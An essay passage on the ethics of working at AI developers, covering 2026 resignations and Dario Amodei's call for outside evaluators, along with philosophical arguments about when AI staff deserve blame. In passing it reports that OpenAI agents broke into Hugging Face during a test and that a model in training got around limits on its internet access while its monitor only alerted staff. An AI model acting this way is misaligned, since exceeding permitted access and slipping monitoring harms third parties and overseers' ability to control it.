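The objections of the summer and autumn came closer together and are harder to untangle. An open letter called *Pacing the Frontier* appeared in July 2026. On 12 September, four days after Jacob Coxon's resignation, Dario Amodei published an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier*. It proposed three steps:

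- developers should let outside evaluators work inside them;
- the industry should coordinate its pace;
- countries should cooperate on the problem.

Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak Of Confidential Data* reports that evaluators such as METR would check whether Anthropic keeps its safety commitments and how well its models are aligned.

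The similar titles suggest that Amodei knew of the letter, but they don't show that it persuaded him. Coxon's resignation may have led him to publish sooner or write more bluntly. The resignation is less likely to be the whole cause, since a company would normally need more than four days to decide to let outsiders inspect it. Amodei might have written much the same essay if Coxon had stayed, because OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face in July and METR had published its report on the attack in August.

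The bills in Congress show that action after a resignation may have other causes. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) describes lawmakers under pressure after Coxon's resignation and the calls for a slowdown. But three of the bills it lists came before Coxon's posts on 8 September. Members of Congress introduced two in July, and Senator Bernie Sanders and a colleague announced the third on 3 September. Two other members announced the Stop Rogue AI Act on 9 September, but they cited the attack on Hugging Face. Coxon may still have improved the bills' chances of passing.

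Some effects of Amodei's essay are easier to trace. Altman promised to match the commitment on outside evaluators, and he probably would not have done so that week without the essay. On 9 October OpenAI said that it was still finalising contracts with the evaluators, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. Nobody has shown that the essay slowed development, and METR's October study of Anthropic can't settle the question, because most of the period it covered came before the essay.

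A chief executive also has more power to act on an objection than an employee does. Amodei can order Anthropic to admit evaluators, whereas Coxon could only hope that somebody would listen. Amodei therefore has less excuse for merely asking. If he thinks the pace is too dangerous, he has to explain why Anthropic should maintain it until its rivals agree to slow down.

David Robinson resigned from OpenAI about three weeks after Amodei's essay and explained why in *The Atlantic*. He had led the writing of the company's current rules for assessing dangerous models and overseen the safety reports for 12 major launches. He argued that OpenAI relies on trial and error, which guarantees that some things will go wrong. Globes' *בכיר נוסף עוזב את OpenAI ומזהיר* summarises one of his examples, in which a model in training got around the limits on its internet access. The monitoring system was supposed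 to shut the model down automatically but only alerted staff.

Robinson wanted developers to learn from nuclear power stations and airports, which use several layers of protection so that one mistake doesn't cause a disaster. He also wanted new science to ensure that more capable models make safe choices when nobody is watching, and wanted it before anyone builds them. Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’* quotes both proposals.

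OpenAI replied that it was working more with outside evaluators, improving its monitoring, and pausing training or holding back models when it needed to slow down. The essay can't have caused much of this, because OpenAI had paused some training in August and September and had cancelled the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra a few days before the essay appeared. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*, mentions no promise by OpenAI to adopt the nuclear industry's methods.

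Robinson considered staying to fight for changes in staff and culture. Playtech's *Un lider OpenAI pleacă după 3 ani și jumătate* reports that building and testing systems left him and his colleagues almost no time for this. A company can make voice nearly impossible just by giving everyone too much work, though Hirschman's theory treats it as something an employee can choose. Robinson thinks outside pressure can give companies a stronger reason to be careful. He hired a public relations firm to handle the attention, which makes his departure a planned attempt to apply that pressure.

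爱范儿's *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026) reports that some readers were unimpressed. One suggested that anybody who leaves an AI company for reasons of conscience should have to disclose how much equity they hold and how much they have sold. Another joked that people discover their principles once they have made enough money. A rich man's argument about monitoring can still be correct, but disclosure would help readers judge his motives. It should include the date of any sale as well as the amount, because an employee who still holds shares loses money if the public believes her warning, while one who sold everything beforehand loses nothing.

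## When individuals deserve blame

Readers who wanted to know how many shares a departing employee had sold were judging him, whatever they thought of his company. Judgements of a person and of his organisation can differ, because the harm an organisation does depends partly on things its members couldn't know or change.

In 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll. *Which Future?* (Nielsen, 2026) recounts that its designers expected an explosion of 6 megatons and got 15. The fallout caused many deaths and exposed more than a thousand people to serious radiation. The designers had assumed that one ingredient, a form of lithium, would hardly react. If they had been right, far fewer people would have suffered, but the designers would have been no more careful. Critics can fault them for leaving too small a margin for error, but the extra 9 megatons don't determine how much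 blame they deserve.

Whether a person is to blame usually depends on:

- control, meaning whether she could have done otherwise at a reasonable cost;
- knowledge, meaning whether she knew what she was doing and that it was wrong, or should have known;
- motive, meaning what she cared about when she did it.

Pressure can excuse someone by reducing her control. *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research* warns that managers at an AI developer can order staff to do research they never signed up for, and that staff can then "abide, or get fired". Being fired is much worse for some people than for others. An engineer on an American work visa may have only 60 days to find another employer, while a well-known researcher with savings may find a new job within days. Even the engineer should try options that carry little risk for her, such as asking for a transfer.

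### The tobacco comparison

In an online discussion in 2025, the psychologist Geoffrey Miller urged people who fear AI to call those who build it evil. Drake Thomas, who works on capabilities at Anthropic, objected that working at an AI company takes less failure of character than working at a tobacco company, even though AI could do far more harm. He didn't set out every step, but his argument seems to be:

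1. What a job shows about someone's character depends on what they think the job does.
2. People who work for tobacco companies know that cigarettes kill.
3. Most people who work for AI companies don't think their work does great harm.
4. So taking a job at an AI company usually shows less failure of character.

Miller called this special pleading by an insider. He argued:

1. Tobacco kills about 8 million people a year, while superintelligence could kill all 8 billion.
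2. AI staff are clever people who have mostly heard the arguments about extinction, and their own chief executives have acknowledged the risk.
3. So they can't excuse themselves by pleading ignorance.
4. They think they are better than tobacco workers mainly because society has spent decades stigmatising tobacco and hasn't yet stigmatised AI.

Thomas and Miller disagree less than it appears. Thomas accepted that a typical AI job does more harm in expectation than a tobacco job, and that someone who shared Miller's beliefs and took an AI job anyway would show worse character than a tobacco worker. The two dispute how much AI staff know, and how far staff are at fault for what they don't know.

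Miller compares tobacco deaths, which happen every year, with AI deaths, which may never happen. The comparison still counts against the AI companies, since even a 1 percent chance of killing everyone amounts to 80 million expected deaths, or ten years of tobacco deaths. But a death toll is a poor measure of character. Two pharmacists might each mislabel a bottle in a moment of carelessness. One bottle goes to a single patient and the other to a hospital, where it kills 50 people. The second pharmacist has done much more harm, but he was no more careless than the first.

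The stakes still matter if people know about them beforehand. A driver with a tanker full of petrol should check his brakes more thoroughly than one delivering bread. An engineer who has heard that her work might help to kill everyone should look into that claim more thoroughly than she would concerns about an ordinary job. The 8 billion lives Miller cites are a good reason to expect this of her.

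His point about stigma is partly right. In a country where everybody knew that cigarettes kill but nobody disapproved of selling them, a man who marketed them to teenagers would still be doing something bad, and the lack of stigma wouldn't excuse him. In reality, however, people learned that smoking kills at about the same time they began to look down on cigarette companies. So the harsh view of tobacco workers may simply reflect what those workers now know, as Thomas's argument requires.

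Miller's claim that AI staff already know about the danger is too simple, because people can hear an argument without believing it, and some industry leaders have dismissed the risk. Another participant mentioned Yann LeCun, for many years Meta's chief AI scientist, and Mark Zuckerberg, who announced a superintelligence project without mentioning extinction. An engineer at Meta may therefore have a better excuse than one at Anthropic, whose chief executive often talks about the danger.

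When pressed, Thomas conceded that it is reasonable to accuse many AI staff of negligence or wilful ignorance, and that this can be a serious failing. But he thought most people would fail in the same way in their position. That makes the failing less monstrous, but still not acceptable. Many drivers glance at their phones, but a school bus driver has a stronger duty not to, and AI staff likewise have a stronger duty to avoid negligence.

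### Mistakes about facts and mistakes about morality

A mistake about the facts can excuse someone, as the philosopher Elizabeth Harman shows in *Does Moral Ignorance Exculpate?* (2011) with the case of Anne, who spoons cyanide into Bill's coffee thinking it is sugar. According to *Ethics Is Hard* (2019), such a mistake is no excuse if the person neglected to investigate or didn't take the evidence seriously, and perhaps also if she holds her belief because she wanted it to be true.

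Gideon Rosen, another philosopher, thinks moral mistakes can excuse people too. If someone doesn't believe he is acting wrongly, and he hasn't mismanaged his beliefs, Rosen holds him blameless. One of Rosen's examples is a Hittite lord who owned slaves more than 3,000 years ago, when nobody he knew questioned slavery.

Harman disagrees, arguing that many people are to blame for doing wrong even though they think their actions are permissible and have formed their moral beliefs with proper care. Nomy Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder, who take a similar view, describe an ancient Roman who loves watching lions kill people at the circus. His culture taught him that this was fine, but his enjoyment of other people's suffering still shows something bad about what he cares about.

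AI staff can make both kinds of mistake. Whether a superintelligence would obey its makers is a question of fact, while whether future generations count is a moral question. By one rough estimate, 8 percent of the people alive today will die within ten years and 86 percent within fifty. Imagine an engineer who cares only about people already alive. He thinks that if developers rush, AI will arrive in ten years, with a 20 percent chance of killing everyone and an 80 percent chance of ending death from disease and old age. If they wait, it will bring the same benefits in fifty years without the danger. The share of today's population he expects to survive is:

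- if developers rush: 0.8 × 0.92 ≈ 74 percent
- if they wait: 14 percent

The engineer therefore wants to rush. Someone who also cares about people who might be born later would probably think a 20 percent chance of ending humanity is far too high. If the engineer is wrong to ignore those people, Rosen would excuse him as long as he had thought about it properly, but Harman would not.

Even on Rosen's view, this engineer has a weaker excuse than the Hittite lord, because he can read his critics' arguments whenever he likes. On Harman's view, critics can be blamed as well as engineers. If it is wrong to call ordinary AI staff evil, Miller can't excuse himself by saying he sincerely thought it was right.

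On Harman's view, people can also be to blame when they follow mistaken moral advice. In *Moral Testimony Goes Only So Far* (2019), she argues that we can gain moral knowledge from what others tell us, and admits that this is in tension with her refusal to excuse false moral views. Suppose a new graduate asks three researchers she admires whether she may take a capabilities job, and they say yes. If they are right, the graduate now knows that the job is permissible, but if they are wrong, she is to blame for taking it, even though she was just as careful in both cases.

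People can also have all the evidence they need and fail to put it together. A tired tester might have two results on her screen that together show a model is cheating, and not notice until the next day. In *When is Failure to Realize Something Exculpatory?*, Harman (2017) thinks such failures sometimes excuse people, but that failing to realise a moral truth generally doesn't. She leaves open what explains the difference, and Abbate (2020) proposes an answer in *On Moral Ignorance and Mistakes of Fact*.

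### Whether believing in the danger makes it worse

The table applies Rosen's and Harman's views to five hypothetical engineers who do the same capabilities work, which in fact makes a catastrophe more likely.

| What the engineer thinks | Rosen | Harman |
|---|---|---|
| The danger is real, but after careful checking she thinks her work reduces it | Not to blame | Not to blame, because her mistake is about facts |
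| There is no danger, and he has read both sides fairly | Not to blame | Not to blame, because his mistake is about facts |
| There is no danger, and he avoids anything that might tell him otherwise | To blame | To blame |
| Her work adds to the danger, but she sincerely sees nothing wrong with that | Not to blame if she has thought about it properly | To blame |
| His work adds to the danger and this is wrong, but he likes the money | To blame | To blame |

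An engineer who believes AI is dangerous isn't necessarily more to blame than one who denies it, since either may be blameless or blameworthy. An engineer who thinks her own work makes things worse has the weakest excuse. But one who denies the danger after deliberately avoiding learning about it isn't much better, and critics also have a practical reason to judge him severely. If they blame only people who admit the danger, AI staff will learn not to look into it, or to keep quiet about what they find.

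People have reported meeting AI workers who resemble the man in the last row. In *Prefatory remarks on 'Oppenheimer'*, Nielsen (2023) describes a senior person at an AI start-up who put the chance of extinction from AI at about 50 percent. Asked why they worked there, they answered that "in the meantime I get to have a nice house and car". A participant in the discussion of Eevee's post met an Anthropic capabilities developer at a party who also said 50 percent but didn't seem to have thought much about safety.

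Two conversations at parties can't show how common such people are, and the start-up employee may not have given the real reason. A reader of *Michael Nielsen remarks on Oppenheimer* pointed out that the employee could surely find another job that paid for a house and car, and suspected that they were conforming to the people around them or lacked the confidence to plan anything different. Either would still be a failing, but a different one from greed.

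Thomas belongs in the first row if he is wrong about his own job. He works on capabilities at Anthropic because he thinks this reduces the risk of extinction, but he also thinks there is around a 25 percent chance that it is an immensely harmful mistake. Acting on such odds isn't always wrong. A surgeon may take a 25 percent chance of killing a patient who would probably die without the operation. But the patient can refuse, and a good surgeon would ask for a second opinion. Thomas also thinks that capabilities work at other AI companies is probably quite bad for the world. He may be right that his own employer is an exception, but that conclusion is convenient for him, so he should check it for bias.

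### The scientists who built the bomb

Nielsen was speaking to an audience that included many people who work on AI, before a showing of the film *Oppenheimer*. He compared their choices with those of scientists on the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs. Nielsen thinks it is more useful to begin by understanding how the scientists saw their situation than by judging them. He considers four examples:

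- Klaus Fuchs and Ted Hall passed the secret of the bomb to the Soviet Union. Nielsen thinks both were trying to do the right thing and made a terrible mistake.
- Robert Wilson joined because he had thought hard about what Nazi Germany might build. He half-heartedly considered leaving when Germany surrendered, but stayed and later regretted it.
- Robert Oppenheimer, who led the laboratory at Los Alamos, feared the Nazis but also wanted success. Nielsen hears self-justification in his later remarks about why scientists have to do such work.
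- Joseph Rotblat left once it was clear that Germany would not make a bomb, although he didn't expect his departure to affect the project.

Fuchs and Hall show that good motives don't make an act right. Wilson's mistake may be the most relevant to AI staff. He joined for a good reason but kept working after it no longer applied. An engineer who joined a developer because its rivals were reckless would be in his position if those rivals agreed to slow down and she went on working as before.

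Oppenheimer said that scientists go ahead when they see something "technically sweet", and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton has referred to the remark. Scientific American gives the physicist Lise Meitner as a counterexample. She was Jewish and had narrowly escaped the Nazis, so she had as strong a reason as anyone to want the Allies to build the bomb first, but she refused to join the project. Her refusal makes it harder to say that no scientist could have resisted.

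Rotblat later founded the Pugwash Conferences, an important forum for nuclear arms control, and won the Nobel Peace Prize. Nielsen uses Rotblat's life to argue that being unable to stop something doesn't by itself justify taking part in it, but that is a lot to conclude from a single case. Most people who resign will never start anything like Pugwash. Rotblat couldn't have known that he would, so if he was right to leave in 1944, it was because of what he knew then.

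The comparison also has limits. The Manhattan Project scientists were making a weapon meant to kill people, while AI developers hope that a catastrophe never happens. But the physicists worked in secret during a war. AI staff have much more freedom to read critics and talk to outsiders about the dangers, so they have less excuse for not thinking about them.

### The problem of many hands

In 1980 the political scientist Dennis Thompson named the problem of many hands. So many officials contribute to a government's decisions that it is hard to say who is responsible for any of them. Thompson thought we should ask what each official did, knew and could have done instead. He rejected the views that only the person at the top is responsible and that the whole group is responsible but nobody in particular.

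The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied the problem to computing in the 1990s. One of her examples was the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation machine that gave several patients massive overdoses. Besides many hands, she listed three other things that stop people from being accountable:

- engineers treat bugs as inevitable;
- people blame the computer;
- companies claim to own software while denying liability for it.

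OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test that people at OpenAI chose to run. People at OpenAI also decided how to isolate the agents and how closely to watch them. It is easy to blame the computer when talking about AI agents, but anyone asking who was at fault has to examine those decisions.

AI professionals tend to pass responsibility on to others. For *Method, Mind, and Morality*, Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026) conducted 57 interviews with them, 30 in 2021 and 27 in 2023. When discussing social harms such as bias, the interviewees most often blamed the data. One, Simon, described AI systems as "bits on bits on bits on bits", so that nobody fully understands or answers for the whole. Another, Edward, said that AI is just a collection of methods, and that responsibility lies with whoever uses it to track dissidents or count whales.

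When asked who should decide between competing goals, the interviewees consistently named other people and institutions. Marco, who had a senior position in AI policy, said his side would point out the conflict and leave the choice to others. Manish and Erik were exceptions. Manish said developers can't close their eyes and blame the data, and Erik blocked a government project to automate scholarship decisions even though his company stood to gain from it.

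Anthis and colleagues interviewed people in many parts of the industry, including a salesman of customer service tools, so their findings may not fit researchers at OpenAI or Anthropic. The interviews also can't show who is actually responsible. Edward is right that a government that tracks dissidents is at fault, but a programmer who built its tracking system may be too.

People who commit a wrong together can each be fully to blame for it, but a group can also do something dangerous although each member acts reasonably. Suppose ten teams each work on one part of a model, and each leaves a 1 percent chance of a serious flaw, which is reasonable for one part. If the flaws are independent, the chance that the model has at least one is:

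1 − 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 9.6 percent

A model can be dangerous even if no team working on it was careless. In that case, the people at fault are those whose job was to assess the whole model, if they released it without adding up the risks.

Executives generally deserve more blame than junior staff because they know more about the whole project and decide when to release a model. They can also usually afford to resign. A junior engineer may know only her own part of the project and have no say over the release date. But she can be more to blame than her managers if she finds a serious flaw and hides it from them, because then she knows something they don't.

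Executives often say that competition leaves them little choice. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which Joe Carlsmith joined the company to help write, admits that a wiser civilisation would develop AI with more caution and less commercial pressure, but adds, "We take full responsibility for our actions regardless." Accepting responsibility is better than blaming competitors, but "we" could mean seven founders or 5,300 employees, and the sentence alone doesn't identify who would have to answer for a particular release.

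### Whether to stigmatise AI staff

Miller wants critics to shame people in the industry, including safety staff at the leading developers, and to offer a way back to those who expose what they have seen. He argues that people judge other people, not abstract risks. If critics say that a company endangers every child on Earth but stay friendly with its staff, he thinks the public will conclude that the critics don't mean it. He also thinks governments will struggle to enforce strict limits on AI unless police and officials see breaking those limits as shameful. He points to slavery and landmines, where moral condemnation and law supported each other.

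Another participant replied that campaigns against weapons and tobacco had mostly attacked companies and leaders, so attacking researchers was largely untested. Shaming might also backfire, as it does when vegans call meat-eaters murderers. Someone else pointed out that nearly everyone eats meat but very few people build advanced AI, so most of the public wouldn't feel accused.

Stigma would probably deter some applicants, but they might be mostly the scrupulous ones. Suppose 1,000 good candidates, half of them scrupulous, would otherwise apply for 100 posts, and stigma puts off 300 of the scrupulous candidates and 50 of the others. Scrupulous candidates then make up 200 of the remaining 650. If the company ignores scruples when hiring, it still fills every post, but with about 31 scrupulous people instead of 50. Stigma slows the company down only if good candidates run short or the company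 has to pay much more for them. The Swiss experiments on immoral work suggest that employers do have to pay more for such work and do lose scrupulous workers.

Stigma could also make staff less willing to talk. Boaz Barak, who was working on alignment at OpenAI, joined a discussion after other participants had brought up Adolf Eichmann, an organiser of the Holocaust. He said he was one of the people the stigma was supposed to deter and doubted it would work. He was open to talking to people who disagreed with him, but not if they made Nazi comparisons. One man's reaction doesn't show how others would respond, but critics need people like him to tell them what is happening inside the companies.

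Staying silent has drawbacks too. Eevee had asked effective altruists not to criticise safety researchers' choice of employer unless the researchers wanted feedback, partly because outsiders can't see a person's reasons. One reply was that silence keeps people who are acting in good faith from learning that others think their work does harm. Another was that nobody would wait for an invitation to object if a friend planned to drive home drunk. A critic can also learn a lot by asking. Talking to the Anthropic developer at the party revealed more about his sense of responsibility than his job title did.

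Restraint is also fairer, because stigma attached to an employer's name falls equally on the pretraining engineer, the researcher who has twice delayed a release and the cook. It is also hard to undo. One participant thought most AI staff were contributing to an atrocity but hesitated to call them evil, because apologising can't put right the mistake of ostracising someone. Others suggested condemning the work instead of the worker, because an engineer can leave a terrible project but may stop listening if she is told she is a terrible person.

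Thomas would blame people for particular acts, such as breaking commitments or making cowardly statements to please others. This is fairer than blaming them for their job titles, and it doesn't exempt his own employer. By his standard, the people who decided in February 2026 to drop Anthropic's pledge to pause owe the public a good explanation, and critics can demand one without knowing anything about their characters.

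Anthropic is more generous to its critics in its constitution than Miller is to Anthropic's staff. In a passage about the possibility that Claude might disagree with the company's strategy or not want to work for it at all, Anthropic writes that "many good, wise, and reasonable humans disagree" with it too. An Anthropic employee therefore shouldn't dismiss people who refuse to work there as fools or fanatics. The passage doesn't show that people who accept a job there are equally reasonable, since that depends on how carefully each of them has thought about it.
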